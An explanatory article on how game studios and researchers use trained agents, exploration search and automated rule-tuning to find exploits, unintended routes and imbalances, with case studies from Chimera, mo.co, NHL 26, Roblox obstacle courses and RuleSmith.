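A game can be dull even when its matchup table looks perfect. Lin and colleagues point out that the easiest way to make every matchup even is to make all the options nearly identical, which leaves players with no interesting choice. Studios that let software adjust the rules towards a target table are particularly at risk of this. The table also does not show whether matches drag on after the winner is obvious, or whether the winning strategy is tedious to play.

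A table of win rates can also hide unfairness between the first and second player. If whoever moves first wins 70 percent of the time, but each option is played first in half its matches, every entry may still be 50 percent. Testers need to record results separately for the first and second player to see the advantage.

The table also omits any option that nobody simulated. Suppose the game with the original 55 percent tower also has a ram, which the testers left out. The ram beats towers in 70 percent of matches but wins only 30 percent against spears, horses and bows. With the ram included, everyone playing towers is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, players bring towers about 44 percent of the time, rams 11 percent, and each of the other units about 15 percent. All five units are worth using, although the ram's average win rate is only 42 percent. A studio that relied on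 the alarm band would have passed the tower when it was the only unit worth using, and would now flag the ram as too weak even though adding it fixed the problem.

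## Trained agents as playtesters in game studios

A designer can see from a win-rate table that one deck is too strong, but not which card or rule makes it strong. Developers at Google and Supercell trained agents on games still in development and also studied how the agents played. Google's agents helped its designers bring a 60:40 split between two decks almost to even, although the first fix failed. Supercell's agents drew attention to overpowered items but missed the best use of one item because of how the studio rewarded the agents.

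### Two decks in Chimera

Google built the digital card game *Chimera* as a prototype to try out machine learning in game development. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Game Development* (Kim and Wu, 2021) describes its rules. Each player has a creature called a chimera and wins by reducing the health of the opponent's chimera to zero. Players summon other creatures into areas called biomes, which have limited space. A creature in the wrong biome, or in an overcrowded one, takes damage repeatedly. A chimera can use a resource called link energy to absorb creatures and evolve into a stronger form.

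The team first trained a neural network on games of random moves to estimate a player's chance of winning from any position. They then had an agent play against itself using these estimates, trained a new network on those games, and repeated the cycle. The agent's win rate against Google's best hand-written player rose steadily over eight versions. Kim and Wu say it also played at a high level against people, but they give no figures.

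The designers meant two of their decks to be equally strong. Evasion Link Gen produced extra link energy and had spells for dodging attacks, while Damage-Heal relied on healing and minor damage. When the best agents played these decks against each other, Evasion Link Gen won about 60 percent of games.

The match records pointed to two problems. The first was that chimeras evolved less often than the designers wanted, although the winner was usually the player whose chimera evolved more. The second was that a creature called the T-Rex was overpowered. Its appearances correlated strongly with wins, and the agent always played it, even when that meant a penalty for using a wrong or overcrowded biome.

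The agent's choice to accept the penalty is better evidence that the T-Rex is too strong than the card's frequent appearance in wins. A card can appear in many wins just because players tend to play it when they are already ahead. But an agent that accepts repeated damage to get a card onto the board is treating the card as worth more than the damage. The agent could be wrong, but it had learned from a great many games.

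The designers doubled the time the T-Rex needed to recover after acting and cut the link energy needed to evolve from 3 to 1. They then repeated the whole training procedure under the new rules. Without retraining, the agents might have kept playing the T-Rex even if it was no longer the best choice. With the new agents, chimeras evolved more often and the T-Rex no longer dominated, but Evasion Link Gen still won 60 percent of games.

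So the T-Rex was too strong, but weakening it did not make the decks equal. A designer who had checked only whether the T-Rex was less dominant would have thought the problem was solved. Kim and Wu don't explain why the split stayed the same. Perhaps the T-Rex had contributed little to the deck's advantage because other cards could take its place. Or cheaper evolution may have helped the deck with extra link energy about as much as the slower T-Rex hurt it. The team could have found out by testing each change separately.

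When the designers looked at individual games, they found that the play was often less strategic than they wanted. They gave both players more starting health and made healing spells stronger, so that the Damage-Heal deck could survive long enough for its healing to matter. They also raised the penalties for putting creatures in bad places, and narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest creatures. The agents then played a million games:

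| Deck | Win rate before | Win rate after | Evolutions per game before | Evolutions per game after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion Link Gen | 59.1% | 49.8% | 1.54 | 2.16 |
| Damage-Heal | 40.9% | 50.2% | 0.86 | 1.76 |

The remaining gap is far too small for players to notice. According to Kim and Wu, the work took days, whereas ordinary playtesting of a new prototype can take months.

The team again made several changes at once, so it is still unclear which one closed the gap. Low starting health is a plausible cause, because short games mainly hurt the deck that needed time to heal. The final figures also come from games between the same kind of agents that had guided the repairs. People might dodge or heal less skilfully than the agents, in which case the decks might not be equal for them. Kim and Wu report no comparable split from human games.

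### How Supercell tests new gear

*mo.co* is a mobile game from the Finnish studio Supercell in which players fight monsters together. They don't fight one another, so there is no table of win rates. Balance depends mostly on whether several kinds of gear are worth using and whether the levels are suitably difficult.

In the talk *Balancing Player Experience without Players*, Supercell data scientist Ojala (2025) describes how the studio playtests with trained bots. Supercell wanted results within hours or by the next day. It had too little data from human play to train bots to copy people, so it used reinforcement learning.

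The bots play a version of the game with the graphics switched off, and a single machine can run about a thousand copies at once. This version uses the game's own code, so the developers can base a reward on anything that happens in a level. The bots also test the real rules, including any mistakes in them, which a simplified copy might not reproduce.

Supercell first trains a general model on all the maps, with random gear, and then specialises it for one level. Specialising takes only 10 to 20 percent of the time needed to train a model from scratch. During this second stage, a genetic algorithm searches for the best combination of gear. Salge and colleagues had used a genetic algorithm to improve the AI players themselves in *Rise of Atlantis*.

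The training method also limits how much the bot can change in one update. Ojala gives the example of a bot that finally kills a boss and receives a huge reward. Without the limit, the update could make the killing blow much more likely but, as a side effect, make the bot less likely to take the right path at the start of the level, so that it would not reach the boss on its next attempt.

For each content update, Supercell runs balancing tests for one to two weeks. Designers get results within hours or days, adjust the gear, enemies or level difficulty, and test again. PocketGamer.biz's *How Mo.co used AI to test the player experience* reports from the same talk that an item may be overpowered if the bots tend to choose it. Ojala also said in the talk that Supercell uses the bots only in development, not as opponents in the live game.

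Ojala's slides do not show how many problems the bots found, or how their findings compared with those of human players. Some evidence suggests that the studio finds the bots useful, since its AI lead, Otto Söderlund, included "bots for balancing" in a list of what Supercell currently does with AI (PocketGamer.biz, *Supercell's AI masterplan explained*). Supercell has been revamping *mo.co* since its worldwide launch (PocketGamer.biz, *Supercell's plan to recapture the hunger and inventiveness of a startup*), but the reasons may have nothing to do with balance.

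### The invisibility gear that bots misused

One item in *mo.co*, the Squid Blades, turns players invisible if they have not attacked recently. The best way for a team of four to use it is to sneak past all the monsters to the boss. Supercell's bots missed this strategy because they attacked monsters on the way, which made the bots visible again.

The cause was the shaping rewards Supercell used to guide the bots through a battle, which can last up to five minutes and involve thousands of actions. From smallest to largest, the rewards were for staying alive, hitting a monster, killing a monster, hitting a boss, killing a boss and completing the level.

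To see how this can go wrong, suppose there are 40 monsters on the way to the boss, each kill earns 1 point, and completing the level earns 50. A team that sneaks past every monster and always completes the level earns 50 points. A team that kills all 40 monsters but completes the level only 60 percent of the time averages 40 + 0.6 × 50, or 70 points. Training would favour the second team, although it fails 40 percent of the time.

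Supercell removed most of the smaller rewards during the second stage of training, leaving only those for damaging the boss, killing it and staying alive. The bots then sometimes learned to use the Squid Blades properly, which suggests that the rewards for fighting monsters were at least part of the problem. But the bots often could not find the boss, presumably because those rewards had also led them through the level from one group of monsters to the next.

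Ojala described several ways to make bots explore more. One is a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, so that training does not settle too early on one way of playing. Supercell found this very useful in general. Another is a penalty for returning to situations the bot has already seen many times, which works only if there are fairly few possible situations. A variant called "boredom paint" makes each tile of the map less interesting every time it comes into view, and works well for exploring the map.

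None of this had solved the problem by the time of the talk, and Ojala called exploration an ongoing effort. Boredom paint might help a bot find the boss, but the bots would still have to discover that they do better by not attacking. All four would have to hold back at the same time, which is unlikely by chance. A reward for getting closer to the boss, like the reward for progress in the boat race, might guide them without rewarding them for fighting. It would need to measure distance along paths that players can take.

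In a balance test, this mistake would make the Squid Blades look weak, and the genetic algorithm would probably drop them in favour of gear that killed monsters faster. A designer who trusted the result might make the Squid Blades stronger, even though human teams could already use them to skip most of the fighting. Supercell's staff could recognise the failure because they knew the better strategy.

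When bots ignore an item, that is therefore weaker evidence of imbalance than when they favour one. Even a preference can mislead, since gear that kills many small monsters may earn a lot of reward without helping a team finish the level. Designers should check how often and how quickly the bots complete the level, as well as how much reward they earn.

### Finding more than one exploit in NHL 26

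Agents can also miss exploits because they settle on the first very good one. A studio then has to fix that exploit and retrain the agent before the agent can find the next. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues tried to avoid this at Electronic Arts, using a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The studio's playtesters look for ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie, and they have to repeat the work as the game changes.

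The agent controlled one forward, alone against the goalie. It used the same kinds of controls as a human player. To keep it from winning through superhuman reactions, the researchers let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its movements. It earned a reward for each goal and smaller ones for moving the puck closer to the net and taking promising shots.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, 20 training runs produced only two ways to score. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left side of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. Anyone who saw only these results could have concluded that the goalie had just two weaknesses.

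The new method trains a series of agents. After each agent finishes training, the program records its usual type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for a shot of that type within two metres of that position, so they have to find another way to score. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and produced ten strategies, including the original two. In a 30-round run, only three of the last eleven rounds produced a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, so the team stopped.

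The developers recognised six strategies from the first run as exploits that human testers had already found. These exploits still worked because the researchers had trained the agents on an outdated version of the game. This is good evidence that the method can find the kind of exploit people find, but Fuchs and colleagues do not report any that the testers had missed. The agents did surprise the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The program had not been recording these goals properly, because it was designed on the assumption that every strategy would end in a shot.

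The method can't tell an exploit from good hockey, so an expert has to review the results.

Agent testing can't confirm that a repair has worked. Two runs on the same version of the game found partly different strategies, so a new run may miss an exploit by chance. Rerunning the old agent isn't conclusive either, because even a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make it fail while the weakness remains. Human testers still have to copy the exploit and see whether it works.

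### Checking for bugs and judging balance

Much of what studios said about AI testing in 2026 concerned quality assurance (QA), which includes checking that a game works as intended. Square Enix, for example, has a testing tool based on Google's Gemini models. The tool analyses the game screen, works out what is happening and moves the controller, according to Automaton's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026). A Japanese government programme is subsidising what is very likely the same tool. The programme's description of the project covers test design, automated play, graphics bugs and text checks, but not balance.

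VGC's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70% of its QA* reports that Square Enix's wider aim is to automate 70 percent of its QA and debugging by the end of 2027. This target does not show how much of the work AI does now.

Separately, Square Enix used reinforcement learning to help balance battles in the role-playing game *SaGa Emerald Beyond*, whose size made balancing costly, according to GDC's description of a conference talk. In *The Dimensional Curse*, another Square Enix talk, Handy lists the main obstacles to this kind of work: training needs a great deal of data and expensive hardware, game simulators are unstable during development, and a rule change can make a trained model useless. Supercell's general model reduces the retraining needed, since the studio does not have to start from scratch for each level.

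Other studios have given less detail. In Haddick (2026), *Team Ninja Is Using AI For Quality Assurance*, the producer Kohei Shibata says Team Ninja uses AI for QA and "various verification tasks", but that people must decide what makes a game enjoyable. Shibata and fellow producer Masakazu Hirayama also distinguish a difficult game from an unfair one, in which players fail through no fault of their own. An agent's loss rate against a boss does not by itself show whether a person would find the fight unfair.

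Capcom's testing agents run for more than 30,000 hours a month, according to *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) by Google Cloud, which supplies the software and describes the work as technical testing. Hours of use are a poor measure of how many faults the agents find.

Bug checks are easier to automate because developers often know the right result in advance, such as a door opening or a player being able to finish a quest. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes agents that receive such objectives in plain language and log the bugs they meet. When an agent succeeds, the system turns its actions into a script that developers can replay using few resources after later changes to the game.

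One replay can't show whether a game is balanced. Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Balance Break?* that nobody knows in advance what win rate a particular combination of settings will produce. Testers have to run many matches to estimate it, and they may have little time. *League of Legends*, for example, gets a balance patch roughly every two weeks.

Mukai and colleagues propose a balance test that developers can repeat after each patch. The developers choose an acceptable range of win rates, such as 40 to 60 percent. A program then varies settings such as a character's attack power and speed to find combinations close to the edge of that range. It tests most combinations briefly and the promising ones for longer. After a patch, developers retest the saved combinations and investigate any that have moved outside the range.

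This also shows how far they can change a setting before the win rate becomes unacceptable. In a simple duel the researchers mapped, the edge of the acceptable region was curved because the effect of more attack power depended on the character's speed. Testing one setting at a time could therefore miss combinations that break the balance. The choice of range still matters, since the tower in the earlier example stayed inside a much narrower band even though it was the only unit worth using.

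## Searching a level for unintended routes

A studio needs many matches to estimate a win rate, but a single run can prove that a level has a shortcut. Suppose a designer builds a level around a dangerous bridge. If one player reaches the exit without crossing it, the shortcut exists, even if the next thousand players all use the bridge. A program that looks for shortcuts therefore needs coverage, which means reaching as many of the places and situations a player could reach as possible. It doesn't have to play like a typical person or win often.

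A thousand runs that all cross the bridge don't prove that every route does, because the program may never have tried a jump that bypasses it.

### The wall with no collision mesh

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts tested whether trained agents could find such faults. They built four small levels in the style of a shooter. In one, a wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so players could walk through it. Another had five places where a player would get stuck. The other two tested climbing and jumping, and one of these had moving platforms.

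Studios often test levels with scripted characters that follow a navigation mesh, a map of where computer-controlled characters can walk. In the level with the faulty wall, the scripted character kept to its map and never touched the wall. The trained agent, which had no map, earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. It soon learned to walk through the wall because that route was shorter.

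The researchers looked for places where players would get stuck by marking each agent's position when its time ran out. The marks clustered in all five of these places. A navigation mesh rarely covers places like these, since nobody expects players to go there.

The researchers had planted these faults, so the results don't show how many an agent would find in an ordinary level. But *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes language-model agents that found a similar fault in a real online role-playing game, where a missing asset let characters pass through walls and floors. The paper counts it among four previously unknown bugs.

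Bergdahl and colleagues also mapped where the agents went at different stages of training. Early on, the agents spread evenly across the level, but once fully trained they kept to a nearly optimal path, so most of the coverage came while they still played badly. A tester who watches only the finished agent will probably see one favourite route, much as agents given ordinary training kept finding the same two shots in *NHL 26*.

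Training also takes too long for a designer who changes a level every few minutes. The agents needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward in the level with the faulty wall, and 342 million in the level with moving platforms. The researchers' machines performed about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers compared to 3,000 human players. At that speed, even the quicker training would have taken at least three-quarters of an hour.

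### How Go-Explore remembers where to continue

Another approach is to reward agents for coverage itself. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Electronic Arts tried this in 2021 with "curious" agents, which earned reward for novelty and covered more of a complex 3D level. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025), a single curious agent reached less than 60 percent of the objects in medium-sized levels, while two cooperating agents reached over 70 percent. Both setups covered less as levels grew.

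*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests why curious agents, which are rewarded for reaching new places, leave parts of a level unexplored. In its example, an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. The rest of the west maze is still new, but the path to it no longer earns any reward, and the agent may have forgotten the way. Even if it remembers, the random actions it uses to explore can throw it off course before it gets back.

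Their algorithm, Go-Explore, avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a saved situation, usually favouring those it has explored little.
2. It restores the game to exactly that point.
3. It plays on from there for a short time, often with random actions.
4. It saves anything new, along with the actions that led there.

A game has too many possible situations to save, so the program groups similar ones and saves one example from each group. If it finds a better way to reach a group, it replaces the saved example.

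Go-Explore soon found an exploit in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A certain sequence of actions keeps the player in a treasure room that should close after a while, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used this exploit.

*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) applied Go-Explore to large modern levels. Sixteen agents shared one archive and explored with random actions. The researchers then compared the places the agents had reached with the navigation mesh. A reached place far from the mesh might be a hole in the level, and a part of the mesh that no agent reached might be blocked by mistake.

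The search consistently found both of the bugs planted in a small level. In a city 1.5 kilometres across, it covered the mesh within 10 hours on one machine and found places where a player could escape the intended area. Continuing from places near unvisited parts of the mesh covered it fastest, but continuing from rarely visited places reached far more positions overall. A search that aims to cover the areas meant for players can therefore miss positions outside them.

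### Asking for a route that breaks the plan

Ten hours is fine for a test that runs overnight, but a designer who has just moved a platform wants an answer straight away. Majercik, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games*, built a tool for this at Stanford University and Roblox, a platform where people make and play games. The designer marks a start and a goal, then asks for a solution that meets certain conditions:

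| Condition | Example of a question it answers |
|---|---|
| Avoid a region | Can players get past without using the bridge? |
| Pass through one or more waypoints | Can they get there by way of the high platform? |
| Use a limited number of jumps | Can they do it with only two? |
| Finish within a time limit | Is there a faster way? |

The tool draws the successful route in the level. It also draws failed attempts while the search is running, which can show a designer why a level is impossible.

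The search uses Go-Explore plus a policy, which is a trained agent's rule for choosing actions. The researchers trained the policy in advance on computer-generated obstacles such as gaps between blocks. The program tries the policy once from each newly saved situation and uses random actions after that. A second try would rarely help, because the simulated game has almost no randomness and the policy nearly always makes the same choices in the same situation.

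Suppose a high wall separates the start from the goal. The designer wants players to go through a gate with a swinging blade, but has left a crate near the wall. To look for other routes, the designer marks the gate as a region to avoid. The search might then go like this:

1. The archive contains only the start. The policy runs towards the goal and stops at the foot of the wall, and the program saves that position.
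2. From the foot of the wall, the policy jumps, but the wall is too high.
3. The program returns to the start and tries random actions. One run enters the gate, so the simulator ends it. Another reaches the crate, and the program saves the new position.
4. From beside the crate, the policy jumps on top, as it learned to do with similar blocks. The program saves this position too.
5. From the top of the crate, the policy's one try falls short. After many random attempts, one clears the wall and lands on the goal.
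6. The program joins the saved actions into a complete route and shows it to the designer.

Saving positions greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose the program used only random actions, and that reaching the crate, climbing it and clearing the wall each worked once in 100 attempts. If it started over every time, it would need about a million attempts to do all three in a row. With saved positions it would need about 300, plus those that led to dead ends.

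Grouping situations by position alone is not always enough. If the designer allows two jumps, a player who reaches the crate with both jumps left is better off than one who has used them. When a query limits jumps, the tool therefore also groups situations by the number of jumps used. It adds elapsed time if objects move, and the positions of any objects that players can push.

The search also favours situations closer to the goal and those reached after passing a required waypoint. This usually saves time, but a shortcut that first leads away from the goal may take longer to find.

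### Thirty-nine hours of play in ten seconds

Roblox runs too slowly for this kind of search, so Majercik and colleagues wrote a separate simulator. It runs about 8,000 copies of a level at once on one graphics card, for a combined total of over 800,000 steps a second. One second of normal play is 60 steps, so ten seconds of searching covers about 39 hours of play.

They timed several search methods on 56 queries logged during their design studies, stopping each search after 90 seconds. Plain Go-Explore often found a solution within a few seconds. Adding the policy made it slightly slower on the easier queries, but it solved more of the hardest third and cut their average time by more than 15 seconds. That average counts each unsolved query as 90 seconds, so it understates how long the hardest ones would take.

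The policy alone rarely solved the queries, because human designers kept building things unlike those in its training levels. Training a policy during the search did not help either. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) found that a policy trained this way eventually discovered more than four times as many new situations as random actions in two Atari games, but those searches ran for much longer than a designer's query, which ends before the training can help.

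### The wall and the lava ring

In a case study the researchers carried out themselves, players were supposed to ride a thin platform and move about on it to fit through gaps in a series of walls. The tool found this solution, but it also found that players could jump over the first wall. The designer raised the wall and queried the tool again. It found no solution, and the designer concluded that the fix had worked.

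The designer then checked whether players could jump around the wall by giving the search waypoints and a region to avoid. They could, but the jump was difficult and not obvious, so the designer kept it as an alternative for experienced players. As with the troops that players hired early in *Rise of Atlantis*, the search could find an unplanned strategy, but the designer had to decide whether it was a fault.

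Four outside designers, three professionals and one hobbyist, also tried the tool. One professional wanted an extremely difficult level. The tool showed that the first version was impossible because the goal was too high. The designer fixed this, then put a ring of deadly lava blocks above the goal for players to jump through. The tool found a way to reach the goal without going through the ring. The designer made the goal smaller and the ring wider, and the next route the tool returned did not use the shortcut.

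This was weaker evidence than the designer may have thought. The tool returns the first solution it finds, so getting the intended route doesn't show that the shortcut is gone. A better check would be to mark the middle of the ring as a region to avoid. Any solution the tool then found would skip the ring, which would show the designer that the repair had failed.

Six students played levels made with the tool and, according to Majercik and colleagues, solved them as the designers expected. When a student succeeded, the researchers asked for a more difficult solution if one existed. The students' success suggests that people can follow the routes the tool finds. It is much weaker evidence about whether shortcuts remain, because there were only six players, none had much experience of obstacle courses, and nobody asked them to look for an easier route.

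### When the search finds nothing

A route that the tool finds may be useless to a person. The Stanford lecture slides *Automating Design Feedback for Interactive 3D Worlds* (2026) show an agent that has learned to walk along a very narrow path. When the lecturers randomly changed some of its actions, its success rate fell almost to zero. A designer could test a suspected shortcut the same way, by repeating it with small errors in timing and direction.

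The simulator is another source of error, because it only approximates Roblox. The researchers recorded an agent's movements in a simple Roblox level, replayed the same actions in the simulator and adjusted its physics until the positions nearly matched. More complicated levels may still behave differently in the simulator. A designer can check any shortcut it shows by trying it in Roblox, but searching the simulator won't find shortcuts that depend on quirks of Roblox's physics that the simulator lacks.

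The tool also starts every run from the centre of the starting region, but a player who arrives at full speed from the previous obstacle might jump farther.

Even with an accurate simulator, the search may run out of time before it finds a route. In the timing test, Go-Explore with the policy's help solved queries that the plain version had failed to solve in 90 seconds. The search found no route after the designer raised the wall, which was encouraging but did not prove that nobody could jump over it. Comparing the wall's height with the highest possible jump would be better evidence, provided there was nothing nearby to climb on.

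Repeating a search helps if the attempts are independent. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of K explorers triggers a fault as 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ, where ρ is the chance for a single explorer. If one search would find a certain shortcut 60 percent of the time, three searches would all miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. But a designer doesn't know ρ for a shortcut nobody has found, and searches that share a faulty simulator will all miss the same things. Designers can roughly estimate the miss rate by planting faults and counting how many the search misses. Yang and colleagues' system, which must also recognise and report what is wrong, succeeded in 55.9 percent of 213 tests with a hidden fault.

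For some small games, software can prove that no shortcut exists. Smith, Butler and Popović did this for *Refraction 2*, a puzzle game that teaches fractions, in *Quantifying over Play* (2013). Players place pieces that bend, split and combine laser beams so that each target receives the right amount of power. In one level, the team wanted players to add 1/12 and 1/12 to make 2/12. The level also supplied two beams of 1/6 to catch a common mistake. The team did not notice until much later that 1/6 equals 2/12, so players could use one of those beams and skip the addition.

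Smith and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that does not use the concept the level is meant to teach. Finding one is a problem in the class NP, meaning a computer can quickly check a proposed shortcut. Proving that a level has no shortcuts is in the class coNP, because the claim covers every possible solution and a single shortcut would disprove it.

Their software handles this by ruling out many arrangements at once. If placing a few pieces already breaks a rule, it can reject every arrangement that includes those placements. On a 10-by-10 board, the software took about seven seconds to create a level that players could solve only by both splitting and combining beams. The most demanding example took about two and a half minutes. The designer had to state only what every solution must include, which is easier than listing every possible shortcut.

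A 3D obstacle course has far too many positions and timings for this approach. *Analyzing Action Games* (Zeleke, Osborn and Sanfelice, 2019) instead describes a character's movement with equations and calculates every place the character can reach. The paper applies this method to *Flappy Bird* and to a simplified Mario who can only stand, run and jump. The calculation can rule out a route under the equations, but the game itself may behave differently. For example, a wall with no collision mesh would still be solid in the equations unless someone had included the fault.

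## Letting software adjust the rules until the game is balanced

A search can show a designer that a wall is too low or a deck too strong, but the designer still has to decide what to change and by how much. Google's designers, for example, chose every repair to *Chimera* themselves. Software can take over some of this work by repeating a loop:

1. The designer chooses which numbers the program may change and sets a range for each.
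2. The program proposes a ruleset, which is one particular setting of those numbers.
3. Agents play many games under that ruleset.
4. The program turns the results into a single number, the loss, which gets smaller as the game gets closer to the designer's target.
5. The program uses all the results so far to propose another ruleset, and the agents play again.

The loop ends when the loss is low enough or time runs out. The program evaluates rulesets only by their loss, so it will accept one with a low loss even if nobody would enjoy playing it.

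### Drawing the target first

Equal win rates are the simplest target, but a designer may prefer a loose form of rock-paper-scissors. Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, let the designer draw the target as a diagram, with arrows showing how often each option should beat the others. The loss is the average squared difference between the measured win rates and the ones in the diagram:

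loss = Σ (measured − target)² / n

Here n is the number of win rates compared.

The researchers tried this on *Workshop Warfare*, a game they had written in which two robots fight on a five-by-five grid. Torch has a short-range flame, Nail shoots in four directions at once, and Saw hurts anything next to it. The program could change 16 numbers, such as each robot's health, damage and speed. For every ruleset, agents using Monte Carlo tree search played 50 games of each matchup. The researchers ran the loop once with a fair target and once with a circular one:

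| Win rate (%) | Fair target | Result | Circular target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50 | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| Saw against Nail | 50 | 64 | 30 | 36 |
| Torch against Nail | 50 | 52 | 70 | 69 |

Calculated in percentage points, the loss is (0² + 14² + 2²) / 3, or about 67, for the fair game and (2² + 6² + 1²) / 3, or about 14, for the circular game. Squaring the differences gives large misses more weight, so Saw's advantage over Nail accounts for nearly all of the fair game's loss. Hernandez and colleagues considered the circular game acceptable and the fair one unsatisfactory. All these win rates are rough, since 50 games leave a margin of error of about 14 points.

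Each search tried 260 rulesets and took about 96 hours. At one point, the program went 40 hours without finding a better ruleset.

The "fair" ruleset also had faults that the target did not cover. Every robot died after one or two hits, so matches were very short. Saw's special attack lasted six units of time and was ready again after three, so it was almost permanent. This is specification gaming again, but by the program that sets the rules rather than by a player. The designer could add match length to the loss or forbid such short waiting times, but only after noticing the problem.

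Players may also respond to new rules by changing what they bring to the game. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) points out that an earlier program for tuning *Hearthstone* cards used a small, fixed set of decks. The program could make those decks almost evenly matched, but players could then build new ones from the altered cards.

### Moving tiles to balance a level

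The loop can also change the level instead of the characters. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2024) uses a survival game on a six-by-six-tile map. A player wins by collecting five pieces of food or by outliving the opponent. A balancing agent improves the map by swapping two tiles at a time, and after each swap, two copies of a scripted player play 14 games.

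The balancing agent's reward is how much the swap moved the win rate toward the target, plus a bonus for reaching it exactly. If the target is 50 percent and a swap lowers the first player's win rate from 80 to 60 percent, the distance from the target falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the reward is 0.2.

An earlier method replaced tiles instead of swapping them, so it could accidentally delete a player's starting position. In the researchers' comparison, it left 38.8 percent of levels unplayable, while swapping left none. The final version of the balancing agent balanced 68.0 percent of the levels that started out uneven. A much simpler program, which swapped tiles at random and undid any swap that made things worse, balanced 59.6 percent. Much of the success therefore came from swapping tiles, and training added about eight percentage points.

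Rupp and Eckert (2025), in *Level the Level*, used an improved version to see whether a map could make up for a difference between the characters. One player was always the standard character, and the opponent varied:

| Levels balanced (%) | Random swaps, undone if unhelpful | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same character | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| Can cross rocks | 46.1 | 80.4 |
| Needs only four pieces of food | 46.6 | 72.3 |
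| Needs only three pieces of food | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Acts only every second turn | 24.6 | 56.5 |

The more unequal the characters, the fewer levels the agent could balance. Some of its solutions were sensible. In one level with the slow character, it separated the two players so that the faster one could not take the other's food.

In other levels, it cut both players off from the food. Neither could win, and the reward treated a draw as perfectly balanced. Rupp and Eckert want a future version to distinguish draws in winnable levels from draws in unwinnable ones.

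### Tuning twelve numbers with language models

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses a loss that penalises draws, and language models play the games. The models can play from a written rulebook, so the researchers do not have to train new agents for every ruleset, whereas Google trained new ones after changing *Chimera*.

The test game, *CivMini*, has two unequal sides on a seven-by-seven grid. The Empire has farmers, who gather resources, and soldiers, who fight. The Nomads have cavalry, which move twice as far and earn resources by killing. A side wins by destroying the other's city or, if both cities survive 16 turns, by having more points. The program can change 12 numbers, including damage, health, unit prices and the points for winning battles, which allows about 19 billion rulesets.

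The loss is

|wE − 0.5| + |wN − 0.5| + 0.5 wD

where wE, wN and wD are the shares of games that the Empire wins, the Nomads win and neither side wins. An even split without draws gives a loss of 0. If one side always wins, the loss is 1. If every game is a draw, it is 1.5, the worst possible value, so this formula would have rejected the levels without reachable food.

The program chooses rulesets by Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It starts with ten random rulesets and plays 16 games with each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of untried rulesets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It next tries the ruleset with the highest expected improvement over the best loss so far. This favours rulesets with a low predicted loss and those whose predictions are very uncertain.

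The program tests each new ruleset in 16 to 64 games, using more when the predicted improvement is larger, and updates the model after each ruleset. It stops after 100 rulesets and returns the one with the lowest measured loss. In the main experiment, this took about 3,500 games and 40 hours on eight graphics processors.

Two untuned rulesets were badly lopsided, in opposite directions. With the default settings of the released code, the Empire won 11.3 percent of 300 games, a loss of 0.77. With another ruleset the researchers had written, the Empire won every game. After tuning, it won 47.6 percent of 500 fresh games, with a 95 percent range of 43.3 to 52.0 percent. With the rulesets from three further runs of the program, the Empire won 51.7, 49.3 and 52.7 percent of 300 games.

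A random search did far worse. It tried 100 rulesets with 64 games each, and the Empire won only 13 percent of games under the best one. A ruleset that lopsided would almost never look even over 64 games, so probably none of the 100 was balanced. This was a single run, but it suggests that balanced rulesets are rare enough in *CivMini* to make a guided search worthwhile.

The loss measures only the fairness part of balance, not whether each side has several plans worth choosing. *RuleSmith* reports 229 different three-turn openings in 300 games, but the models choose their moves partly at random, so this variety does not prove that each side has several good plans.

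### Balanced for whom?

*RuleSmith* used two versions of the same language model, one with four times as many internal parameters as the other. The researchers tuned a ruleset for each of the four possible pairings, then tested every ruleset on all four. The table gives the Empire's win rate over 100 games, with the Empire's player named first:

| Tuned for | Weak v weak | Weak v strong | Strong v weak | Strong v strong |
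|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak v weak | 48 | 32 | 73 | 55 |
| Weak v strong | 81 | 47 | 91 | 75 |
| Strong v weak | 37 | 6 | 52 | 29 |
| Strong v strong | 53 | 24 | 81 | 51 |

Each ruleset is close to even for the pairing it was meant for. But the ruleset that gives 52:48 for a strong Empire against weak Nomads gives 6:94 when the strengths are reversed.

The numbers in that ruleset help explain why. Nomad cavalry need four attacks to kill a soldier, while soldiers need eight to kill a rider. In the ruleset for two strong players, both need three. The program had apparently made up for the weak Nomad player by giving the Nomads tougher units. When the stronger model played the Nomads, it had both tougher units and more skill.

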